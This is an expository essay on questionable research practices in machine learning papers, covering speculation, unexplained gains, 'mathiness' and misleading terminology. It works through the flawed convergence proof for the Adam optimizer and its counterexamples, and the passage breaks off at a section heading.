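# Mathiness, speculation and unexplained gains in machine learning papers

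## The four patterns and the papers that named them

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticizes the explanations, mathematics and terminology that machine learning papers use to turn results into claims. This is a separate concern from the familiar one that other researchers cannot repeat the results. The paper lists four patterns. Authors present speculation as explanation. They report an improvement without finding out which part of their method produced it. They use mathematics that impresses readers without supporting the claim, which Lipton and Steinhardt call "mathiness", a word borrowed from the economist Paul Romer. They also misuse language, choosing terms that imply more than anyone has shown.

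Zachary Lipton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, wrote the paper for a workshop on debates in the field at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) later published a version in its magazine *Queue* that names in the text many researchers whom the first version identifies only by reference number. Lipton and Steinhardt chose to use examples from their own work and otherwise to prefer the work of established researchers and institutions they admired, because a junior researcher might suffer from the attention and would have no equal chance to reply. They also wrote that having one of these patterns does not make a paper bad. Because they picked their examples rather than sampling them, the examples illustrate the patterns but don't show how often they occur.

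### How an empirical machine learning paper works

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) estimated from a rough keyword search that 180 of the 194 papers accepted in 2017 by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference, had an experiments or evaluation section. Those experiments usually test a model, which is a formula that turns an input (the pixels of a photograph) into an output (the label "dog"). The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them, which researchers write together as $\theta$.

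Training means finding good values for $\theta$. The researcher chooses a loss $\ell$, a function that is large when the model's output $f_\theta(x)$ is far from the right answer $y$, and averages it over $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the average loss rises as that parameter rises. Training moves every parameter a short way against its slope, then computes the slopes again and repeats, often for many thousands of steps:

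$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Computing the gradient over all the data at every step is slow, so in practice researchers estimate it from a small random batch of examples, which makes the procedure *stochastic* gradient descent. The rule that converts gradients into steps is the optimizer. The researcher fixes the step size $\eta$, or learning rate, before training. Such settings are called hyperparameters, and they also include the number of layers in the model and the batch size. Tuning a method means training it repeatedly with different hyperparameters and keeping the best. Every trial takes computing time, and a group can easily use far more of it on one method than on another.

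A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers split their data into a training set, a validation set for tuning, and a test set for the final score. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) applies the same rule to computing research in general, recommending that researchers tune on one set of workloads and report results on another. A benchmark is a public dataset with an agreed test set and scoring rule, and a baseline is an existing method that authors compare with their own.

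Suppose a paper reports 84% on a benchmark where the baseline gets 80%, and the new method differs from the baseline in three components. An ablation study removes or replaces one component at a time and measures the change. If the score stays at 84% without the first component or without the second, but falls to 80% without the third, then the third produced the gain. But if the authors tried two hundred hyperparameter settings for their own method and copied the baseline's settings from an old paper, some of the four-point gain may come from that search.

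Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences. They submit papers by a deadline, a few volunteer reviewers score each one, and the organisers accept or reject it in a single round. Researchers usually submit a rejected paper to the next conference. *AblationBench* (2025) reports that 48% of ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations.

### What each pattern is

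Lipton and Steinhardt accept speculation in papers, because intuitions often come before anyone can state them precisely and readers benefit from hearing them. They object when a paper words a guess like a finding, so that readers mistake it for one. They give an example from a 2017 paper that Steinhardt wrote with Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, which said that the data's high dimensionality and many irrelevant features give an attacker more room to construct attacks. The claim may be true, and the paper's experiments are still valid, but none of them measured the effect of dimension. Their counterexample is the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. That paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction at length, but keeps all of this speculation in a section headed "Motivation".

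The second pattern is the failure to identify the source of a gain. A mild and famous instance is the 2012 paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It proposed several techniques at once without ablations, and later work found some of them unnecessary. Nobody disputes the result, but readers could not learn from the paper which techniques to copy, and anyone who copied them all would have done needless work. Lipton and Steinhardt are lenient about this case because the experiments took so much computation at the time and the result was too important to hold back. Failure to identify the source of a gain is also the only one of the four patterns for which they cite no paper of their own.

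Lipton and Steinhardt define mathiness as mixing formal and informal claims without explaining how they relate. One form is the spurious theorem, whose conclusion does not support the paper's main claims, whether or not its proof is sound. Their example is the discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains", a piece of probability theory, in a 2015 paper by Steinhardt and Liang. Steinhardt now concedes that it had limited relevance to their learning algorithm but might have given readers a sense of depth. Another form is a claim that is neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. In a 2014 paper on why neural networks are hard to train, Yann Dauphin and colleagues drew on physics to claim that in high dimensions, all local minima (points from which every small step makes the loss worse) of a certain class of random functions are likely to have an error very close to that of the global minimum.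 This could mean that the gap vanishes as the dimension grows, or only that it is small at typical settings. Without a theorem, readers cannot tell which is meant, so they cannot check the claim. A third form is the passing appeal to theory. For example, authors cite the "no free lunch" theorem to excuse methods that come without guarantees, though the theorem does not rule out methods that have them.

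Misuse of language, which can put a misleading name on an accurate measurement, comes in three varieties. A suggestive definition gives a technical object a name whose everyday meaning helps persuade readers. Lipton did this himself in 2016 when he named a component of a learning method "intrinsic fear". An overloaded term already has a precise meaning, but authors reuse it for something else. A suitcase word, a term from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, has several meanings. Lipton's example is "interpretability", which different authors use for unrelated goals.

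In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment that shows how much wording alone can inflate a claim. They built an automatic scorer that rates how far a claim goes beyond a paper's own evidence, from 0 (well supported) to 1 (overstated). They then took a real paper about how numerical representations of sentences shift during training, held its evidence fixed, and rewrote one claim several ways. A version that began with "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, while one that claimed to "formally prove" convergence scored 0.85.

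### Romer's mathiness and what the 2018 paper kept of it

Romer (2015) coined the word "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, three years before Lipton and Steinhardt adopted it, to describe a fault he saw in his own specialty. He contrasted it with good mathematical theory, which makes tight links between words and symbols and between theoretical and empirical statements. Mathiness also mixes words and symbols, but it "leaves ample room for slippage" in both links.

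Romer's model of good practice is Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth. "Capital" in Solow's theory is a variable in the equations, a quantity in the national income accounts, and a word for observable things such as machines and buildings. Someone who doubts a statement about capital can check the algebra or the figures. Romer contrasts this with a 2010 paper in which Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott introduced a new input to production called "location", which has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing observable. Other economists had already given "location" exact meanings in theories of geography and product differentiation. Readers may assume that those meanings carry over, but they do not, because McGrattan and Prescott's equations are different. They also assert, without explanation, that a country's supply of location is proportional to its number of residents. Romer asks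 whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as one more five-year-old, and the model provides no way to tell.

Romer pressed the point in a later post, *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker*. McGrattan and Prescott use the Wal-Mart brand to illustrate what they call technology capital, and a firm needs one unit of it at each location. Romer calculates that if the number of locations equals the population, Wal-Mart must be using more than 300 million units, yet McGrattan and Prescott's prose treats the brand as unit number one. His figure depends on reading the paper as setting one location per resident, whereas the passage he quotes says only that locations are proportional to population. His complaint holds without the figure, because the paper's wording does not make clear what a unit is.

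Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, “Mathiness”, and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations…* reproduces the economist Noah Smith's objection to this contrast. Smith argued that Solow's model leaves a large unexplained residual, that economists then carve "human capital" out of it, and that human capital is hardly easier to measure than location. Romer replied that a coarse map is still a map, and offered a $10,000 bet that "location" would never lead to a revision of official US statistics. Smith's objection counts against human capital, which Romer had also held up as a good example, but much less against plain capital, since Smith grants that Solow tied it to structures, machines and vehicles.

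Romer's article also accuses a group of growth theorists of using mathiness to campaign for models of perfect competition and against models in which firms have market power. Mathiness, he wrote, lets academic politics masquerade as science. Smith, in Noahpinion's *paul romer on mathiness* (2015), noticed that most of the targets were economists Keynesians were already quarrelling with. Romer explained in *Mathiness and Academic Identity* that he objected to a style, not to the assumptions or structure of anyone's model. He also distinguished mathiness from honest error, pointing out a mistake in a proof by Robert Lucas that he said was not a sign of mathiness.

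Romer argued that economists used mathematics to protect doctrines in a dispute between factions. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a similar style in machine learning but attribute it to something closer to a convention that researchers follow to satisfy reviewers. When Lipton was early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a draft needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not defending it.

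They also changed the scope of the word. Their quotation from Romer stops after the slippage between words and symbols, omitting his second slippage, between theory and evidence. Their inclusion of spurious theorems may also go beyond what Romer intended. The economist Dietz Vollrath, whose reading is summarised in Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, distinguished mathiness from "decorative math", which makes a paper harder to follow without changing any of the model's conclusions. He thought Romer meant the disconnection between language and mathematics. By that standard, a theorem unrelated to a paper's main claim is decoration. It becomes mathiness in Romer's sense once the surrounding prose suggests that it supports the claim, and in an applied paper the mere presence of a theorem can suggest this.

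### Suggested causes

One of several causes Lipton and Steinhardt suggest is complacency, the attitude that strong results excuse weak arguments. Authors who have beaten a benchmark may feel free to add an untested explanation of the result, or to skip the experiments that would test it. Reviewers may also be tempted to accept a flawed paper, because when there is only one round of review, they cannot be sure that the authors will fix the flaw after a rejection or that the next reviewers will notice it.

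Another possible cause is the field's rapid growth from about 2012, after the first successes of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). Each reviewer had more submissions, and a smaller share of reviewers had experience. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that newer reviewers may be more likely to demand novel architectures and to let a spurious theorem pass. Experienced reviewers with too many papers may fall back on a checklist, which favours formulaic work.

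Researchers also have incentives from outside the field. Descriptions of programs in human terms appeal to journalists. A 2014 article in *Wired*, for example, called one type of neural network a "simulated brain". In Lipton's experience, investors are sometimes drawn to start-ups whose research has had press coverage, and some have funded companies on the basis of one paper. Lipton and Steinhardt add that a surge of interest in chatbot companies coincided with descriptions of dialogue systems in human terms, and that they could not tell which had caused which.

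Lipton and Steinhardt headed this discussion "Speculation on Causes Behind the Trends", following the first of their own rules. The label is accurate, since they tested none of these causes and could not have used their examples to decide among them. If growth and inexperience were mainly responsible, the patterns should be more common among newcomers, but they deliberately left that group out.

### Attempts to count

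The claim that the patterns are trends is also speculation. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that the patterns "appear to us to be trending" but gave no count of any of them, for 2018 or for an earlier year. The patterns may be no more common than they used to be, since Lipton and Steinhardt themselves cite much older complaints. Drew McDermott criticized suggestive names in AI in 1976, and in 2009 Timothy Armstrong and co-authors criticized gains over weak baselines that did not add up to overall progress.

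Other researchers have since counted practices related to these patterns. *NIPS* (2018) systematically reviewed experimental practice in papers on supervised learning, where a model trains on examples with known answers. Of the papers reviewed, 91% had no uninformed baseline (the score that guessing would earn), and only 55% compared the new method with a state-of-the-art one. About a third gave confidence intervals, and 3% gave a formal statistical comparison. These figures show that many authors did not establish how large a gain was, but finding out how many failed to identify its source would take a count of missing ablations and unequal tuning.

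The evidence on speculation is thinner. *Position* (2026) audits ten hand-picked papers from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Eight made causal claims implicitly and two explicitly, and none included a test that could have proved its claims wrong. *Position* warns that the sample is too small to show how common the problem is across the field.

The amount of mathematics in a paper is easy to measure but is a poor guide to mathiness, which depends on whether the mathematics connects to the claims. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), which rests on attempts to re-implement published methods, found that papers with more equations per page were harder to reproduce. The most readable papers had 2.25 equations per page, against 3.6 to 3.9 for the rest. The number of equations was statistically related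 to a paper's readability but not to the difficulty of its algorithm. These results seem to support Lipton and Steinhardt, but a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), complicates them. It modelled how long reproduction took and found that papers with more proofs took less time, up to about one proof for every two pages, and that having no equations at all was bad.

Language has the largest counts. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, devised a measure of how far a sentence treats a technical object as a person. They hide the word for the object, say "the model", and ask a language program how likely "he" or "she" would be in the gap compared with "it". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

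$$A = \log\frac{P(\text{human pronoun})}{P(\text{non-human pronoun})}$$

A score of zero means that the two are equally likely. The average score rose steadily across about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. Among abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model, that share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

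So the wording did become more human, which is the best evidence of a trend in any of the four patterns. This evidence covers only part of the pattern, because terms can mislead without sounding human. The measure also does not separate harmful wording from harmless wording. The high-scoring sentences that Cheng and colleagues print include one about a system that "must decide" whether to admit a job to a server, which would mislead nobody, and another stating that large language models do not actually think.

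Two recent projects work with whole papers. James and colleagues applied their overstatement scores to 10,641 claims from 872 conference papers, but they kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, and designed the collection to train a detector, not to estimate the rate of overstatement. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 390 AI-generated papers with matched human ones on six faults of reasoning and presentation, which are not the same as Lipton and Steinhardt's four patterns. It cites the 2018 paper's argument for only one measure, which flags papers that print a table of results but give no concrete example of an input or an output.

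## Mathiness: the convergence theorem for the Adam optimizer

To show how common spurious theorems are, Lipton and Steinhardt point to the paper that introduced Adam, now the default optimizer for training neural networks, including large language models. They make two independent complaints about the paper's convergence theorem. The first is that the theorem covers only convex problems, so it is "perhaps unnecessary" in an applied paper about non-convex ones. The second is that other researchers later found its proof was wrong.

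### Adam's update rule

Plain stochastic gradient descent uses one learning rate for every parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a rule that adjusts the step for each parameter separately. The optimizer keeps a running average $m$ of the parameter's gradient $g$:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}$$

It keeps a second running average, $v$, of the gradient's square:

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

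It then updates the parameter:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hyperparameters $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. With Kingma and Ba's default of $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a squared gradient has half its weight left after about 690 steps, whereas with $\beta_2 = 0.1$ it loses nine-tenths of its weight at every step. The full algorithm also corrects both averages for having started at zero, but this correction shrinks as training goes on.

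Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ removes the scale of the gradient. If the gradient is always 5, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both settle at 5, so the parameter moves by $\alpha$ at each step. It moves by the same amount if the gradient is always 0.05. Users can therefore often guess a reasonable step size before they know how large the gradients will be.

Kingma and Ba designed Adam to combine the strengths of two earlier optimizers, AdaGrad and RMSProp. AdaGrad divides the learning rate by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so the rate can only shrink. RMSProp, like Adam, uses an exponential average of squared gradients, so older gradients count for less.

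### The theorem

Kingma and Ba analysed Adam in a framework called online optimization. At each step $t$ the optimizer has to commit to a value $\theta_t$ before anyone reveals the loss function $f_t$, which in training is the loss on the next batch of data. The regret after $T$ steps is the total loss minus the total for the best single value chosen in hindsight:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta)$$

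They considered only convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl or a straight line and have no local minimum worse than the global one. They assumed that the gradients are bounded, the parameter values stay within a bounded distance of one another, the step size shrinks as $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$, and $\beta_1$ decays towards zero. They claimed that under these conditions Adam's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ for any sequence of such functions. The average regret $R(T)/T$ would then shrink to zero, so in the long run Adam would do at least as well as the best fixed value.

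The loss of a neural network is not convex. When introducing their experiments on multilayer networks, Kingma and Ba acknowledged that their analysis "does not apply to non-convex problems" but wrote that Adam often did better than other methods on such problems.

The theorem was closer to the paper's experiments on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss. In those experiments the step size shrank as the theorem requires. On a dataset of movie reviews, where most input features are zero, Adam did as well as AdaGrad, as the paper had predicted from the theory. The paper concluded that the experiments "confirm the analysis on the rate of convergence in convex problems". But results on two datasets cannot confirm a statement about every sequence of convex functions, and the theorem turned out to be false.

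Even a true version of the bound would have had little practical use. Kingma and Ba let $\beta_1$ decay by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, and suggested a value such as $1-10^{-8}$, so close to 1 that $\beta_1$ hardly changes. But the last term of their bound has $(1-\lambda)^2$ in its denominator, which multiplies the term by $10^{16}$. The term does not grow with $T$, so its contribution to the bound on average regret goes to zero as $T$ increases. But with gradients and distances of ordinary size, a training run would need more than $10^{16}$ steps before the bound guaranteed anything useful.

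### The step that fails

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, a paper that first appeared in 2018 and won a best paper award at ICLR that year, located the error. Kingma and Ba's proof follows the squared distance between the current value $\theta_t$ and the best value $\theta^*$. After they add up all the steps, their bound on the regret contains, for each parameter, a multiple of this sum:

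$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} (\theta_t - \theta^*)^2 \;\Gamma_t, \qquad \Gamma_t = \frac{\sqrt{v_t}}{\alpha_t} - \frac{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}}{\alpha_{t-1}}$$

The distances are not known in advance, so the proof replaces each squared distance with the largest possible one, $D^2$. Each $\sqrt{v_t}/\alpha_t$ in the sum then cancels against the same quantity in the next term, which leaves a total of order $D^2\sqrt{v_T}/\alpha_T$. Since $\alpha_T = \alpha/\sqrt{T}$, this grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the rate in the theorem.

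The replacement is valid only if $\Gamma_t$ is never negative. Suppose $\Gamma_t = -6$, the true squared distance is 0.5 and $D^2 = 4$. The true term is $-3$, but the replacement makes it $-24$. The new sum is smaller than the old one, so it is not an upper bound.

For plain gradient descent, $\Gamma_t$ is never negative, because there is no $v$ and the step size only shrinks. The same holds for AdaGrad, because a sum of squares can only grow. In Adam, $v$ falls whenever small gradients follow a large one, and it can fall much faster than the step size. When that happens, the effective learning rate $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ rises and $\Gamma_t$ is negative.

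### A counterexample with three slopes

An error in a proof does not show that the theorem is false. Reddi and colleagues showed this separately, with a problem that has a single parameter $x$. They restrict $x$ to the interval $[-1, 1]$ and move it back to the nearest end if a step takes it outside. The loss functions are straight lines that repeat every three steps:

$$f_t(x) = \begin{cases} Cx & \text{at steps } 1, 4, 7, \dots\\ -x & \text{at all other steps}\end{cases}$$

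with $C > 2$. Over three steps the losses add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best fixed value is $x = -1$. They set $\beta_1 = 0$, which leaves only the current gradient in $m$, and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$. These choices satisfy Kingma and Ba's conditions on the hyperparameters. Kingma and Ba's algorithm does not restrict $x$ to an interval, but their theorem requires bounded distances, and the interval guarantees them.

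Take $C = 3$, which gives $\beta_2 = 0.1$, and keep the step size $\alpha$ constant. After a few cycles $v$ repeats three values. Writing $v_1$ for the value after the slope of 3, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ for the values after the two slopes of $-1$, we have

$$v_1 = 0.1\,v_3 + 0.9 \times 9, \qquad v_2 = 0.1\,v_1 + 0.9, \qquad v_3 = 0.1\,v_2 + 0.9$$

The solution gives these moves:

| Slope | $v$ | $\sqrt{v}$ | Adam's move | Plain gradient descent |
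|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.207 | 2.865 | −1.047α | −3α |
| −1 | 1.721 | 1.312 | +0.762α | +α |
| −1 | 1.072 | 1.035 | +0.966α | +α |
| Sum | | | +0.681α | −α |

Gradient descent moves towards the minimum at $-1$, while Adam moves away from it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, Adam would cross from $-1$ to $+1$ in about 880 steps and then stay near $+1$, the worst point in the interval. The three losses add up to $1$ at $+1$ and to $-1$ at $-1$, so the regret grows by about 2 every three steps, and the average regret approaches about $2/3$ instead of zero.

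The slope of 3 should outweigh the two slopes of $-1$, but it also enlarges the $v$ that divides it, so the resulting move is only a little larger than $\alpha$. By the time the small slopes arrive, $v$ has fallen again, and each of them produces a move of nearly the same size. Adam's moves therefore depend almost entirely on the sign of the slope, and two of the three moves go in the wrong direction.

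Reddi and colleagues' proof also covers a shrinking step size, and it shows why they chose that value of $\beta_2$. The large slope produces a move of at most $\alpha_t/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$. Their $\beta_2$ makes $\beta_2C^2$ equal to $1-\beta_2$, so each small slope produces a move of at least $\alpha_t/\sqrt{2(1-\beta_2)}$ (unless it reaches the end of the interval). Two such moves total at least $\sqrt{2}$ times the large one, which is enough to make up for the decrease in step size within a cycle.

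Nobody trains networks with $\beta_2 = 0.1$, so this example alone has little bearing on practice. Reddi and colleagues therefore proved that for any fixed $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which the usual settings satisfy, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not vanish. They also ran Adam with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$ on a problem whose slope is 1010 once every 101 steps and $-10$ on the other steps. Adam again went to $+1$, although the minimum was at $-1$. They argue that the problem resembles some real training runs, in which a few batches produce large, informative gradients whose influence fades too quickly.

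### AMSGrad and the error in its own proof

Reddi and colleagues proposed a small change, which they called AMSGrad. It divides by the square root of the largest $v$ so far instead of the current one:

$$\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1}, v_t)$$

Since $\hat v$ never falls and the step size never rises, $\Gamma_t$ cannot be negative. In the example with slopes 3, $-1$ and $-1$, $\hat v$ stays at about 8.2, so the moves become $-1.047\alpha$, $+0.349\alpha$ and $+0.349\alpha$. Their sum is $-0.349\alpha$, so $x$ goes to the correct end. Reddi and colleagues also found, in what they called a preliminary study, that AMSGrad reached a lower loss than Adam on logistic regression and on a small image network.

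Their proof of AMSGrad's convergence had an error too. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, examined a term in which $1/(1-\beta_{1,t})$ multiplies

$$(x_t - x^*)^2 - (x_{t+1} - x^*)^2$$

where $\beta_{1,t}$ is the value of $\beta_1$ at step $t$. Reddi and colleagues had replaced the fraction with the larger constant $1/(1-\beta_1)$. This raises the total only if the difference is positive, which means that the step brought $x$ closer to $x^*$. Tran and Le calculated the first two steps of AMSGrad on the problem with slopes 1010 and $-10$. The difference was about $+0.0013$ at the first step and $-0.0009$ at the second.

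So Reddi and colleagues had made the same kind of mistake they had found in Kingma and Ba's proof. They replaced a smaller number with a larger one without checking the sign of what it multiplied. Tran and Le found this second mistake in Kingma and Ba's proof as well, and in three other convergence proofs. They posted their paper on 7 April 2019, and Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof twelve days later. The corrected bound was looser by only a constant factor, so the conclusion of AMSGrad's theorem needed little repair, whereas Adam's theorem was false.

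### Choosing the settings after the problem

Adam kept working at settings for which Reddi and colleagues had proved that it can fail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain this by the order in which the problem and the hyperparameters are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fix $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those values, whereas someone training a network starts with the problem and then tunes the hyperparameters.

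The three-slope problem shows how much the order matters. With the slopes still at 3, $-1$ and $-1$ and $\beta_1 = 0$, the drift changes direction when $\beta_2$ rises past about 0.47. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the three moves add up to about $-0.52\alpha$, which takes $x$ to the minimum. A large $\beta_2$ makes $v$ change slowly, so Adam divides all three slopes by almost the same number, and the slope of 3 again counts for three times as much as a slope of $-1$.

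Zhang and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. For a fixed class of problems, Adam converges if $\beta_2$ is above a threshold and $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. The threshold rises with the number of batches the data is split into. The theorem does not require convexity, but it assumes that gradients change at a limited rate. Convergence here means that Adam approaches points where the gradient is zero, or only gets near them when the batches disagree. These points need not be minima. An earlier version, *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), covered only training that goes through the batches in random order, and its proof ran to about 44 pages. The 2026 version shortens the proof to about 18 pages and also covers training that draws a batch at random from all of them at each step.

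They also tried 2,500 combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on two image datasets. With a large $\beta_2$, the error was small for almost every $\beta_1$, but in one region where both values were small, it was about 1.4 times larger. They advise users whose training goes badly to raise $\beta_2$, especially with small batches, and then to try values of $\beta_1$ below $\sqrt{\beta_2}$.

Reddi and colleagues had already written that users would need "problem-dependent" settings, but they thought this would typically mean separate values for every dimension, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive optimizer. Zhang and colleagues showed that one pair of values can be enough.

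### A counterexample for every fixed setting

The 2018 result did not cover settings with $\beta_1 \geq \sqrt{\beta_2}$, and it needed steeper slopes as $\beta_1$ or $\beta_2$ approached 1. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, July 2026) removed both restrictions. For any fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ below 1, it gives a convex problem on $[-1, 1]$, with slopes between 1 and 3 in absolute value, on which Adam's average regret stays above zero.

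They use the same cycle of three slopes but make the large one $2+\delta$, for a small positive $\delta$. Suppose first that the large slope is exactly 2. The three slopes then cancel over a cycle, and so do the three values of $m$ once they settle. But $v$ is largest just after the large slope, so Adam divides the positive value of $m$ by a larger number than it uses for the two negative values. The moves therefore add up to a drift towards $+1$. A sufficiently small increase in the large slope preserves this drift but puts the minimum of the total loss at $-1$. Adam ends at $+1$, and its average regret approaches $2\delta/3$.

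Heilman and Mohanty then extended the argument to several other optimizers. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, also shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every step, so they moved the problem to the interval $[-4, -2]$, where this shrinkage pushes in the same wrong direction. Muon is a newer optimizer designed for whole matrices of parameters. With only one parameter, it moves by $\alpha$ against the sign of the averaged gradient, so the three moves are $-\alpha$, $+\alpha$ and $+\alpha$.

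The new theorem does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because Heilman and Mohanty choose $\delta$ after they know $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. At the practical settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, their formulas give a drift in the wrong direction only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005, and the average regret is then below 0.00004. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which is common for language models, the limits are about 0.003 and 0.002. Other problems can produce a larger average regret at similar settings. On the one with slopes of 1010 and $-10$, an optimizer stuck at $+1$ has an average regret of about 0.2, though that is still small compared with the slopes.

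Heilman and Mohanty also object to Zhang and colleagues' proof that Adam can diverge when $\beta_2$ is small. They report that the functions in the example are discontinuous except in one case, and that one condition seems to exclude some settings the result should cover. They consider the problems fixable and suggest a different example. They do not dispute the proof that Adam converges when $\beta_2$ is above the threshold.

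### Was the theorem only ornament?

People kept using Adam after the theorem was refuted, which suggests that the case for using it did not rest on the theorem. They could have switched to AMSGrad, which needs essentially no more time or memory and has a valid guarantee for convex problems, but Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used. Their examples of language models trained with Adam or AdamW include GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, all at $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which is within the range of the 2018 counterexample. In 2025, ICLR gave Kingma and Ba's paper its Test of Time Award, seven years after honouring the paper that refuted the theorem.

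This is good evidence that the theorem was irrelevant to the paper's main claim, which is that Adam works well in practice, including on large neural networks. Experiments supported that claim, and the refutation did not affect them. A correct proof would not have made the theorem more relevant, because a guarantee for convex problems does not show whether a network will train well. The response to AMSGrad supports this, since most users did not switch to it even though its theorem was valid.

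Some researchers relied on the theorem. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016), a paper about convergence in a common type of neural network, restates it as "Adam has no-regret" and credits Kingma and Ba with the proof. It lists gradient descent and AdaGrad as having the same guarantee, so an argument that needs only some optimizer with this property would still hold without the theorem. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, still gives Adam's regret as of order $\sqrt{T}$, even though the error has been corrected.

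The best defence of the theorem is that Kingma and Ba stated it precisely enough for someone to refute it. Reddi and colleagues could compare the proof with the update rule, find the quantity that had the wrong sign, and design AMSGrad to keep it positive. Their counterexample led to further variants of Adam and to Zhang and colleagues' advice about $\beta_2$ and batch size. It is uncertain how much credit the theorem deserves, because Reddi and colleagues were also responding to failures that people had already seen in training. Even without a faulty proof to correct, someone might have worked out why rare large gradients lose their influence.

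The theorem was useful to researchers who study optimizers but of almost no use to readers deciding whether to train a network with Adam. Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint concerns those readers and seems right, but the case is mild because Kingma and Ba said in their abstract that the bound applies to convex optimization and repeated the restriction where it mattered most. The false step in the proof does not make the case worse, since an error is not in itself mathiness, as Romer said of Lucas. Software that checks proofs line by line could have caught that step, but it could not have shown that the theorem was irrelevant to the choice of Adam for training a network.

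### Other forms of mathiness

In Lipton and Steinhardt's other examples, the fault does not depend on an error in a proof. One is Steinhardt's paper with Liang, which discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains". These are based on the strong Doeblin chain, a random process that has some minimum chance of restarting at every step, whatever its current state. A reader might check every line of this discussion, find nothing wrong, and still learn little about whether the paper's learning algorithm works.

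Dauphin and colleagues made a claim with a different fault, vagueness. They said that the local minima of certain random functions are likely to have an error "very close" to that of the global minimum. This was part of their evidence that neural networks are hard to train because of saddle points, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, rather than bad local minima. Lipton and Steinhardt read it as partly a numerical claim about typical settings, but no one could refute it without first deciding what "very close" means. Reddi and colleagues could refute Kingma and Ba with three straight lines because the theorem specified which functions it covered and how fast the regret could grow. Lipton and Steinhardt add that the paper's broader point, that minima tend to have lower loss than saddle points, is clearer and that Dauphin and colleagues tested it by experiment.

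The no free lunch theorem is precise and true. Roughly, it means that no learning method does better than any other on average over all possible problems. But real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones, and a researcher who assumes something about the problem may be able to prove guarantees, as Zhang and colleagues do by limiting how quickly gradients can change. When a paper cites the theorem to excuse a method's lack of guarantees, the error is in how the paper applies the theorem, so checking the theorem itself would not reveal it.

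## Whether readers can tell decorative mathematics from real

A theorem that gives users little guidance can still help a paper through review if reviewers take mathematics as a sign of depth. Lipton's colleague assumed they do when advising him to add equations. Lipton and Steinhardt write that reviewers tend to credit a paper with more technical depth if it has more equations, even ones that are hard to follow. They cite no data, so their claim rests on testimony. The counts of equations per page described earlier concern how hard machine learning papers were to reproduce, not how reviewers scored them. A direct test would compare reviewers' scores for the same paper with and without an irrelevant theorem.

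### An irrelevant formula in an abstract

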